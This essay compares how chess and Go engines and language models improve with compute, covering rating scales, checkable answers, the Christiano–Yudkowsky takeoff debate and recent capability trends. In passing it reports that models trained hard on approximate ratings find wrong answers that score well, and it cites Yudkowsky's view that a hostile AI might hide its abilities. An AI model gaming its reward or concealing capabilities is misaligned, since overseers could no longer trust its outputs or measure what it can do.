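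On this reading, both facts about chess software also hold here. More compute with the same method gave roughly the expected return, and a better method gave more. A plot of ability against only total training compute would show GPT-5 as a move to less compute and greater ability, much like Ataraxos after DeepNash.

Other comparisons suggest that pre-training compute alone has become a poor guide to a model's ability. A contributor to the forum discussion *How to update if pre-training is dead* estimates that two Chinese models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2, each used 100 to 200 times less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5. The contributor's estimate falls to perhaps 70 to 140 times after adjusting for the two models' more efficient design. OpenAI has not confirmed the compute figure for GPT-4.5.

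Outsiders have even less information about the closed models of 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity each of five leading developers uses, but outsiders can't calculate a single model's training compute from these estimates. In another forum discussion, *My picture of the present in AI*, a contributor guesses from the amount of memory on Google's chips that Anthropic's Mythos model might have about 10 trillion parameters. Even a correct parameter count would not be enough to calculate training compute, which also depends on the number of training tokens and on how many parameters the model uses for each token.

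Counting only the final training run leaves out much of the compute used to develop a language model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* cites media reports that OpenAI spent most of its 2024 compute on experiments, not on training its released models or running them for customers. Stockfish's developers likewise test each small change in huge numbers of games. In both fields, some of what looks like better methods comes from this uncounted compute.

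### Letting a model reason for longer

A language model can use more run-time compute by writing more before it answers. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that producing a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter. A model of Chinchilla's size would therefore use about 1.4 × 10^13 operations to write a 100-token answer, and about a hundred times as many if it first wrote 10,000 tokens of reasoning. Training the model took about as much compute as producing 400 million of these longer answers would.

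This is one reason developers no longer follow Hoffmann's rule closely. The rule, about 20 training tokens per parameter, minimises the loss for a given training budget but ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), many developers now train a smaller model on far more text than the rule recommends, because it will take less compute to run. Jones found a similar trade-off between training and run-time compute in Hex.

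Long answers help only if the model writes something useful in them. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, learned to do this through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers could be checked. OpenAI published two graphs of o1's accuracy on a difficult American mathematics competition, one against the compute used in reinforcement learning and one against the compute used to answer. In both, accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. The compute axes had no numbers, so outsiders couldn't tell how much accuracy rose with each tenfold increase in compute. The trend also can't continue indefinitely, because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

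These curves resemble the ones for chess engines, but the models do not run a chess-style search. Monte Carlo tree search relies on counting how often it has tried each move. Eric Jang told the Dwarkesh Podcast that a language model would almost never produce the same step of reasoning twice, so the counts would stay near zero, too low for the usual formula to use. A Go program can also evaluate an unfinished game, whereas a half-finished argument is hard to judge. Language models sometimes try one approach, abandon it and try another, which achieves something similar to tree search without an explicit tree. Jang thinks explicit forward search could still return in some form.

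Training is less efficient without such a search. AlphaGo Zero's search suggested an improvement at every move. A language model may write more than 100,000 tokens and then be trained only on whether the final answer was right. That signal carries at most one bit of information, and training has to spread it over every token, including the ones that were irrelevant or wrong. The model can still learn over many attempts, because steps that more often lead to correct answers are reinforced more on average, but it needs many more attempts than it would with a method that identifies the good steps.

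### Do checkable answers recreate the conditions of chess?

The simplest way to use more run-time compute is to try a problem many times. How much this helps depends almost entirely on whether anyone can recognise a right answer. Suppose a model solves a hard problem on 2% of its attempts. A perfect checker would have an 18% chance of finding a correct answer among 10 attempts and an 87% chance among 100. If there is no way to tell right answers from wrong ones, picking an attempt at random succeeds 2% of the time, however many attempts the model makes.

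Taking the most common answer is a possible substitute, and it works well when wrong answers vary and correct ones agree. But if the model gives the same wrong answer on 30% of its attempts and no other answer is as common, more attempts make it more certain that the wrong answer will be chosen. MoGo had a similar problem in capturing races, where extra simulations reinforced its choice of bad moves.

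Most checkers fall between these extremes. Suppose a checker passes every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones, and a model generates answers until one passes. If 2% of the model's answers are correct, then out of every 10,000, the checker passes 200 correct answers and 98 wrong ones. The accepted answer is therefore right 67% of the time, and a faster computer won't raise that figure. On a problem where only one answer in a thousand is correct, the accepted answer is right just 9% of the time, so harder problems require better checkers.

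Checkable tasks therefore have some, but not all, of the conveniences of chess. The table compares three kinds of work on the five properties from the beginning of this discussion.

| Property | A proof in a formal language | A computer program with tests | A business negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything relevant is visible | Yes | Usually | No, the other side hides its limits |
| No chance | Yes | Usually | No |
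| An exact, cheap simulator | Yes, software checks each step | Running the program, which may be slow | No |
| A clear final result | Yes | Only as good as the tests | Partly; a better deal may have been possible |
| A cheap evaluation of unfinished work | No | Roughly, from the tests passed so far | No |

Formal proofs come closest, but a half-written proof can't be judged by anything as simple as counting the pieces, which was the main difference between chess and Go. In that respect mathematics looks more like Go before AlphaGo, and a model has to learn from training which approaches are promising. Jang made the same distinction between tasks more loosely. He thought mathematics was somewhat like a search, in which one can go back and see which paths look good, while a negotiation is "less of a tree".

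Programming provides more feedback along the way, since a programmer can run unfinished code. The easiest case is rewriting existing software, because the old version shows what the new one should produce. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an April 2026 report in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reimplemented a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own. The report's title presents this as evidence that AI can do some coding tasks that take weeks. A programmer designing a new toolkit would have no old version to compare it against, and users might disagree about whether it was any good.

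Mathematics and programming both have checkable answers, but they don't advance exactly together, so other factors must matter too. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the Capabilities Index with 166 and set a record of 170 on the index's mathematics version. It scored 164 on the software engineering version, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had a lower overall score. The gaps are small, and each company chooses what to train for, but a forecaster could not have predicted the order from the properties of the tasks.

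Chess also provides a constant supply of suitable practice, which a checker doesn't, because a program that plays against itself always has an opponent of its own strength. A model learning mathematics needs problems that it can solve sometimes but not always. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, the verdicts don't show which approach is better. As the model improves, someone has to keep supplying harder problems or find a way to generate them automatically.

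For work without a checker, developers can ask people to rate the answers, or train another model to imitate those ratings. Either method gives the program a score to improve, but the ratings are approximate, and a model trained hard enough on them will find wrong answers that get good ratings. The Stratego program Ataraxos played much worse when its search was free to exploit the quirks of its own network. Its developers discovered this by playing more games, but a company that trains a model to give strategic advice might wait years to learn whether the advice was good.

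## Whether similar compute curves mean similar speed of progress

Even if language models, Go programs and chess engines all respond to compute in the same way, AI could improve much faster or more slowly than computer chess did. A graph of strength against compute doesn't show how long each gain took, and how steep it looks depends on the units chosen for strength.

### Rating points and winning odds

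A lead of d Elo points corresponds to odds of 10^(d/400), where the odds are a player's expected points divided by the opponent's. In the five-domain regression, chess programs gained 242 points for each tenfold increase in compute. A program with C times its opponent's compute therefore leads by 242 × log10(C) points, and its odds are

10^(242 × log10(C) / 400) = C^(242/400) = C^0.605.

So a constant gain of 242 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute means that the odds of winning grow as compute to the power 0.6. Doubling the compute multiplies the odds by about 1.5. The same conversion works for the other games with measured slopes, and for the imaginary game in which the highest random number wins.

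| Game | What varied | Elo gain from a tenfold increase | Odds grow as compute to the power | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four and Pentago | Training compute | 220 | 0.55 | 3.5 |
| Chess | Run-time compute | 242 | 0.61 | 4.0 |
| Go | Run-time compute | 246 | 0.62 | 4.1 |
| Drawing random numbers | Number of draws | 400 | 1.00 | 10 |
| Hex | Training compute | 510 | 1.28 | 19 |

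Whether returns to compute diminish depends partly on the unit of measurement. In Elo, returns diminish steeply in every row, because each further gain of 100 points requires multiplying compute by a constant factor. In odds of winning, they diminish in chess and Go, stay constant in the random-number game and increase in Hex.

### Felten's argument for Elo

Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten used the chess record to question whether AI could improve explosively. In January 2018 he wrote on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy that hardware and algorithms had both improved exponentially for decades while chess ratings rose in a straight line. He suggested that designing better machines might work the same way. If so, an AI that designed its own successors might not set off the "intelligence explosion" that the statistician I. J. Good had called unquestionable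 in 1965. In Felten's model, intelligence rises at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, so over time T it grows roughly as T log T, only slightly faster than linearly.

Some readers replied that a straight line in Elo is exponential growth in quality. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*, Felten accepted the mathematics. He described a second scale, ExpElo, which exponentiates each rating and predicts results from the ratio of two ratings instead of the difference. The two scales make identical predictions, but the chess record is a straight line in Elo and an exponential curve in ExpElo. Since anyone can rescale any measure like this, Felten asked which scale is the most natural measure of intelligence at the task. For chess he chose Elo, because chess officials had adopted it long before the debate about AI and because the U.S. Chess Federation divides players into classes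 that are each 200 points wide.

That history shows that nobody picked Elo to make computers' progress look smooth. It is weaker evidence that equal steps in Elo are equal steps in intelligence. A player can expect to score about 76% against someone rated 200 points lower at any level, but this doesn't show that going from 1400 to 1600 takes the same improvement in thinking as going from 3400 to 3600.

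A reader named Sami Liedes objected that people can only rank players by how good they are, so any numerical scale is arbitrary. Felten conceded that this was arguably correct for chess, but said that other tasks have a natural measure, such as the share of images a recognition system gets wrong. The concession is awkward because chess was his main example from AI. Error rates don't remove the problem. If a system's error rate halves every year, from 8% to 4% to 2%, its errors fall exponentially, but its accuracy rises from 92% to 96% to 98% and seems to be levelling off.

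The choice of scale also affects Felten's model of self-improvement. With natural logarithms, exponentiating T log T gives T^T. As T goes from 10 to 20, T log T rises from 23 to 60, while T^T rises from ten billion to about 10^26. Both scales describe the same AI, so we can't tell from either one whether its intelligence has exploded. That depends on what the AI can do at each stage. Chess offers little help here, because an engine with a higher rating is no better at designing its successor. Felten claimed only that diminishing returns were very plausible and that Good's conclusion was therefore open to doubt.

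Growth on either scale has to stop at perfect play. Felten imagined a player who makes one non-optimal move every two games. In half its games it would play perfectly, so it would score at least 25% against a perfect opponent, which puts it less than 200 Elo points behind. He cited research by Ken Regan that put perfect play at about 3600, and expected ratings to level off within a few years. They do appear to have slowed. Thompson and colleagues give the best engine 3547 in July 2021, and the Computer Chess Rating Lists had Stockfish at 3652 in April 2026, a rise of about 22 points a year, compared with the 50 that Felten reported. (Rating lists differ in where they set the scale, so 3652 doesn't refute Regan's estimate.)

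### Why slopes in different units can't be compared

Thompson and colleagues fitted power laws to their data and found that chess ratings rose as compute to the power 0.05. Kaplan's team found that the prediction error of language models fell as compute to the power 0.05. The match is meaningless because prediction error has a real zero, reached by a model that predicts every token with certainty, while the zero of the Elo scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would lower the exponent without changing the predicted result of any game. The fit also implies that ten times the compute adds 122 points to a program rated 1000 and 366 to one rated 3000, which is hard to reconcile with experiments in which the gains shrank as programs got stronger.

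The same problem affects a comparison with the wider economy. The researchers compare their exponents of 0.02 to 0.11 with estimates of 0.25 to 0.4 for the effect of physical capital on national output, and conclude that an extra unit of traditional capital brings far more benefit than an extra unit of compute. But if they had measured chess and Go in odds, the exponents for those games would have been about 0.6, and compute would have looked more productive than capital. Temperature errors and drilling success rates do have a real zero, but nobody has a way to convert degrees of forecast error into dollars of output.

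Exploitability in poker also has a true zero, which an equilibrium strategy reaches. The upper bound that CFR guarantees on exploitability falls as a power law, with an exponent ten times that of language models' error. Yet a program that is already hard to exploit may win hardly any more from ordinary opponents after another tenfold increase in compute, while a small fall in a language model's average error can accompany a large change in what people use it for.

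Benchmark scores have a floor and a ceiling, and the mix of questions largely determines the shape of the curve between them. If a test contains many questions of similar difficulty, a model that improves steadily will fail nearly all of them for a while and then pass nearly all of them. If the questions range evenly from easy to hard, the same model's score will climb gradually. One of Felten's readers asked whether somebody who scores 75% on a mathematics test is 50% better at mathematics than somebody who scores 50%, which can't be determined from the scores alone.

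One way around the problem is to keep performance in its own units and estimate how much more compute the old method would have needed for the same result. In an example from Yudkowsky, IBM's Deep Blue was rated around 2700 and ran at 11.8 billion arithmetic operations a second, while Deep Rybka 3, about a decade later, reached 3202 on 2.4 billion. At 242 points per tenfold increase in compute, Deep Blue would have needed about 120 times its compute to gain those 502 points. Rybka used about a fifth of Deep Blue's actual compute, so better methods reduced the compute needed by a factor of nearly 600.

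But that figure depends heavily on the slope. The old program Rebel gained only about 120 points from ten times the compute. If Deep Blue had gained as little from extra compute, the factor would be about 75,000. The count of Deep Blue's operations also appears to leave out its 480 specialised chess processors, so the real factor could be even larger. Expressing progress as a multiple of compute makes different tasks comparable, but where a curve is nearly flat, a small uncertainty in its slope makes the multiple very uncertain.

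### The same curve on two calendars

Chess programs used about 38% more compute each year, so a tenfold increase took 1/log10(1.38), or about seven years. Epoch AI reports that the compute used to train the largest AI models grows about fivefold a year, or tenfold every 1.4 years. If chess compute had grown that fast and each tenfold increase had still added 242 rating points, ratings would have risen by 242 × log10(5), or 169 points a year, instead of 34.

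To go from scoring 10% against a fixed champion to scoring 90%, a program has to gain 763 Elo points. That takes about 22 years at the slower rate and four and a half at the faster one. These figures illustrate how much the yearly rate of improvement matters. They are not a forecast for chess or for language models, which have different curves and use a different kind of compute.

The calculation also probably overstates what faster hardware alone would have done. Part of the 242 points came from better programs, and programmers would not have had good ideas five times as often just because hardware improved faster. Testers have measured how much an unchanged program gains from more compute. At those rates, fivefold yearly growth in compute would add about 84 points a year to Rebel and 147 to Stockfish 3. Even the lower figure is more than twice the rate at which chess programs actually improved.

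Fields of computing have differed this much. The table shows the yearly growth in compute that Thompson and colleagues estimated for their five domains, with Epoch AI's figure for comparison.

| Domain | Yearly growth in compute | Time for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 38% | 7.1 years |
| Weather forecasting | 51% | 5.6 years |
| Oil exploration at BP | 70% | 4.3 years |
| Go | 95% | 3.4 years |
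| Protein folding (five systems) | 145% | 2.6 years |
| Training the largest AI models | about 400% | 1.4 years |

Chess had the slowest growth of all. Go programs gained almost the same number of points as chess programs from each tenfold increase in compute, but their ratings rose by an average of 84 points a year, more than twice as fast. AlphaGo's jump accounts for part of the difference, and the Go ratings go back to the 1970s while the compute figures begin only in 1990. Still, a forecaster who used the chess record to predict the pace of progress in Go would have greatly underestimated it.

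Rapid growth in compute also costs money. In chess, falling hardware prices offset most of that cost. Thompson and colleagues estimate that the cost of hardware improved by about 48% a year. If a dollar bought 48% more compute each year, a developer whose compute grew fivefold each year would still need to spend about 3.4 times as much every year. After five years, a $100 million project would have become a $44 billion one. Thompson and colleagues expect progress in many fields to slow as hardware improves less quickly, because exponential increases in compute would then mean exponential increases in cost. Progress could therefore be very fast for several years and then much slower, even if performance kept following the same smooth curve against compute.

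Christiano's gradual takeoff is not slow in this sense either. His essay, which he and Yudkowsky discussed in 2021, has a section headed "Slower takeoff means faster progress". If AI becomes powerful gradually, systems well short of superintelligence will already be changing the economy. World output now grows by just under 3% a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. Christiano expects output to double over four years before it first doubles in one year, and doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. His view resembles the chess record in its smoothness, but it does not imply fifty years of steady improvement.

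### Smooth measures and sudden effects

A curve for one method also doesn't determine when somebody will find a better one. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes the writer Gwern's argument that progress consists of "stacked sigmoids", S-shaped curves in which each method improves slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off. The overall trend continues only if another method takes over in time. In chess, successive versions of Stockfish kept the trend going. Gwern pointed out that in Go, programs based on Monte Carlo tree search had stagnated before AlphaGo. Nothing about the earlier method guaranteed that its replacement would arrive, even though a line drawn through both periods may look regular.

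Yudkowsky also complains that people find the smooth trend only in hindsight. In a dispute over OpenAI's GPT models that grew out of his exchange with Christiano, Matthew Barnett pointed out that the models had mostly continued an existing trend on Penn Treebank, a standard test of how well a model predicts text. Gwern replied that nobody could have told from the scores (lower is better) why a model at 0.80 would be useful when one at 0.90 was largely useless. Yudkowsky called the gradualist argument a "shell game" because it starts with a smooth score and ends with a prediction about abilities that have no known relation to that score. He said people could use the score as a guide only if they had watched the same history on a few other planets.

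Christiano answered that he was happy to predict benchmark results, the jobs AI does or the money people pay for it, and that Yudkowsky should propose other measures if he disliked those. This is a fair demand, because a measure chosen in advance can't be picked to fit the results. Elo ratings meet this standard because they were in use before computers played well, and they measure what programmers wanted, which was to win games. Text prediction meets it less easily, because developers choose it as something they can train on and then hope that useful abilities will follow.

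Economic output is closer to what people care about, but it can lag behind ability. Yudkowsky expects regulators to hold back products such as self-driving cars, and he thinks an AI with hostile aims might hide what it can do. Output could then rise gradually while ability rose much faster. Neither problem arises in chess, where nobody needs permission to run a stronger engine and an engine that deliberately played badly would lose.

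Christiano and Yudkowsky also drew different lessons from human evolution. Apes changed gradually for millions of years, and then humans developed mathematics and spacecraft in an evolutionary instant. Christiano argued that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology. He expects progress to be smooth in whatever is being optimised and thinks it can be sudden in everything else. Since AI companies will optimise for usefulness, he expects usefulness to rise steadily. Yudkowsky answered that humans had not been selected for building nuclear plants either, yet brains shaped by making hand axes and outwitting rivals were general enough to do it.

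Christiano's principle explains the chess record well, since programmers optimised for winning and their programs got better at it smoothly. It is less reassuring about abilities that developers don't aim for. A company might train a model to write software and find that it has also become good at breaking into computers. Under the principle, the second ability could appear suddenly even if the first improves smoothly.

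Feedback could produce an abrupt change even in a quantity that developers do track. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The reactor's behavior depended on its multiplication factor, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The team pulled out a control rod six inches at a time, and after each step the neutron level rose and settled at a new value. After a final twelve inches the factor reached 1.0006, and the level doubled every two minutes until they shut the reactor down. If a reactor starts with 1,000 neutrons and has a factor of 0.999, almost none remain after 10,000 generations, whereas with a factor of 1.001 there are about 22 million. An AI that improves itself might cross a similar threshold if each improvement started to lead to more than one further improvement of the same size.

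Christiano answers that AI which is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI which is great at it, so people will see research speed up gradually. Yudkowsky replied that "before" might mean a month. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander mostly sides with Christiano on this point. He notes that programming assistants already speed up AI research a little, with people doing the rest. He argues that as the assistants improve, the human share of the work will shrink towards zero, and going from a thousandth of an hour of human labour per breakthrough to none would hardly matter. This assumes AI can usefully do part of the research before it can do all of it. Programming assistants support that assumption, but they don't show how long the intermediate stages will last.

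### Recent trends in language models

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. That length has grown exponentially. The two organisations track much the same series of models, so whether recent progress counts as linear or exponential depends on the choice of scale, as it did with Elo and ExpElo.

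Both trends have sped up. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The newer rate of 15 points a year implies an earlier rate of about 8, so a forecast that extended the earlier trend for two years would have been about 14 points too low. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days over the whole series since 2019. Task length grows about 17-fold in a year at the shorter doubling time and less than 4-fold at the longer one. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months, using a stricter version of METR's measure that requires 80% success.

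In March 2026, METR issued a correction that lowered its values for recent models by up to 20%. At a doubling time of 89 days, newer models would make up the difference in about a month, so the correction matters less than it sounds. A more serious problem is that METR's tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, as it warned in May. It could say only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least that level. Chess testers avoided this problem because a stronger engine can always play against another engine. METR has to find longer tasks and establish how long people take to do them, which gets slower and more expensive as the models improve.
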